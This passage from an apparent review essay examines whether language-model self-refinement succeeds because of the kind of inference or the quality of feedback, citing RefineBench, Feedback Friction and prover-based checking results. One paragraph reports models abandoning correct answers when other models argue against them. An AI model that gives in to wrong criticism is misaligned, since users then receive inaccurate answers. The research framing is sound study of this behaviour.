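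That gain nearly vanished when the prompt asked only for a general check instead of giving a step-by-step checking procedure. Deduction without a checker therefore seems to lose most of its advantage unless the model follows a checking procedure itself. It can do this in Blocksworld because the prompt contains every rule and the starting position. Stav and colleagues likewise found the most consistent unaided gains on highly verifiable tasks. Abductive questions seldom come with a checking procedure.

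The knowledge-graph result suggests that an abductive hypothesis behaves much like an inductive program once a computer can run it. In both cases, the feedback shows which items the hypothesis gets wrong, revision can beat fresh attempts, and a wrong hypothesis can still pass the check. But the knowledge-graph hypotheses were already close to inductive ones. Abductive ProofWriter would be a better test, since its answers are particular facts that a program can check. Tafjord et al. and Salimi et al. report scores for it, but these are for single answers without revision.

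### The same tasks with better feedback

A stronger test of the second explanation keeps the tasks and models fixed and changes only the feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 problems in 11 subjects, including maths, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

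| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, given all the criteria | Fifth turn, told which criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points without feedback. When the researchers revealed only half of a checklist, models fixed the items they were shown and had trouble with the rest. So these models could often repair an answer but couldn't tell what was wrong with it. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed criterion can also reveal part of what the answer should contain.

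Lee and colleagues also compared subjects. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both gained little in maths and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. If the type of problem determined the response to refinement, we would expect more overlap in the subjects where models improve, although a subject is only a rough guide to the kind of inference.

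Even good feedback doesn't always lead a model to the right answer. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model had up to ten rounds to solve each problem. A second model, which saw the right answer and a full solution where one existed, explained the first model's mistakes without giving the answer away. Better feedback helped. For example, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with detailed feedback and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback, and on AIME even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short.

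Both Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model passed 20% when the same kind of problem used the rules of base 16. Both tasks are deductive, and the feedback on both came from the same model with a worked solution. The feedback was worse for the base-16 version, but the models fell short even of a target lowered to allow for this. Neither the kind of reasoning nor the quality of the feedback explains the difference on its own. The models also had to be able to do the arithmetic that the feedback called for.

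### Does the kind of inference decide which checks are possible?

Someone who favours the first explanation can reply that the kind of inference determines how good a check can be. A program can verify a derivation from stated premises, but the prompt alone doesn't generally settle whether a rule holds for unseen cases or whether an explanation is true. If the check in turn determines the response to refinement, the second explanation only describes how the first one works.

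The reply is right about checks that use only the information in the prompt, but a checker can know more than the model does. A doctor can confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, and a researcher can compare an explanation with an answer key. These checks are sound, even though the model still has to make an abductive guess. Researchers who hold the answers could run such a check on induction or on open explanations, so the empty last column of the table could in principle be filled.

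A deduction may have no good check in practice, because a prover can accept a mistranslation of the question. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) measured acceptance and faithfulness separately on e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences with written explanations. The prover accepted 99.7% of the best method's translations, but no method was faithful to the original meaning more than 66.3% of the time. The loop keeps a version only if acceptance doesn't fall from the previous round, but acceptance is weak evidence of whether the translations are becoming more faithful.

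The kind of inference therefore affects which checks are likely to exist. It is still disputed whether it has any further effect once the check is the same. In the MalAlgoQA result in the table, two of the models corrected fewer errors than random choice among the other options would have, which could be an effect of abduction. But it may instead be a problem with multiple-choice questions, or with models, since Jiang and colleagues saw something similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models kept returning to one or two options even after feedback had ruled them out.

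### What else differs between the studies

Starting accuracy alone can reverse the apparent effect of revision. In the Game of 24 results above, Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's score by 16 points and lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 33, even though the two models had the same correction rate and R1 spoiled a smaller share of its right answers. R1's score fell because it started with 83 right answers and only 15 wrong ones, while GPT-4o started with 17 right and 81 wrong. A gap in starting scores like the one Abe and colleagues found could make revision look more useful for abduction than for deduction, even if revision corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates in both.

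The number of possible answers matters too. A sound check helps much less with an open question than with a multiple-choice one, because ruling out one wrong explanation still leaves many others.

Stronger models may also use the same feedback better. Much of the evidence on testing rules comes from GPT-4 in 2023, while the Lean results come from recent models trained to write proofs. In RefineBench, after five turns of full feedback, Llama-3.1-8B passed 30.1% of the problems and o3-mini passed 98.2%. But general ability isn't a reliable guide, since GPT-5 started ahead of o3-mini (27.5% against 19.5%) and finished well behind it, at 79.0%. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) points out that when each model revises its own draft, as here, the comparison leaves open whether the models would still differ given the same draft and the same exact feedback.

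Giving in can also look like reconsidering. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had other models argue against the answers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on 327 questions. When the model was right and its challenger wrong, Qwen ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the reverse was true, they ended with the right answer 84.1% and 93.2% of the time. Both models often gave in even when they were right. Training for accuracy improved their first answers but not this behaviour.

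These figures show how good a challenger has to be before listening to it pays. Take only the disagreements in which one side is right, and let r be the share in which that side is the challenger. Let h be the probability that a model with a right answer ends with it, and y the probability that a model with a wrong answer ends with the challenger's right one. Ignoring the challenger gives an accuracy of 1 − r, and listening gives (1 − r)h + ry. Listening is better when

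r > (1 − h) / (1 − h + y).

The threshold is about 36% for Qwen and 45% for Gemma. In RefineBench the feedback came from the marking scheme, so a model that complied with everything would do well without judging the feedback. Such compliance fits the second explanation, since a compliant model's answers can only be as good as the feedback, but it also means that large gains from reliable feedback don't show that a model can tell good criticism from bad. Models complied with challengers but resisted the feedback in Jiang and colleagues' study, probably because a challenger offers another answer to adopt, while that feedback hid the answer and left the model to find it.

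A result's row in the table can depend on how each kind of reasoning is defined. Liu and colleagues classify stating a rule as abduction, which would move the List Functions result to the bottom row and make abduction with a partial check one of the best-studied combinations. He and Chen classify testing a rule as induction, so by their definitions a loop like Zhu's contains all three kinds of inference in every round.
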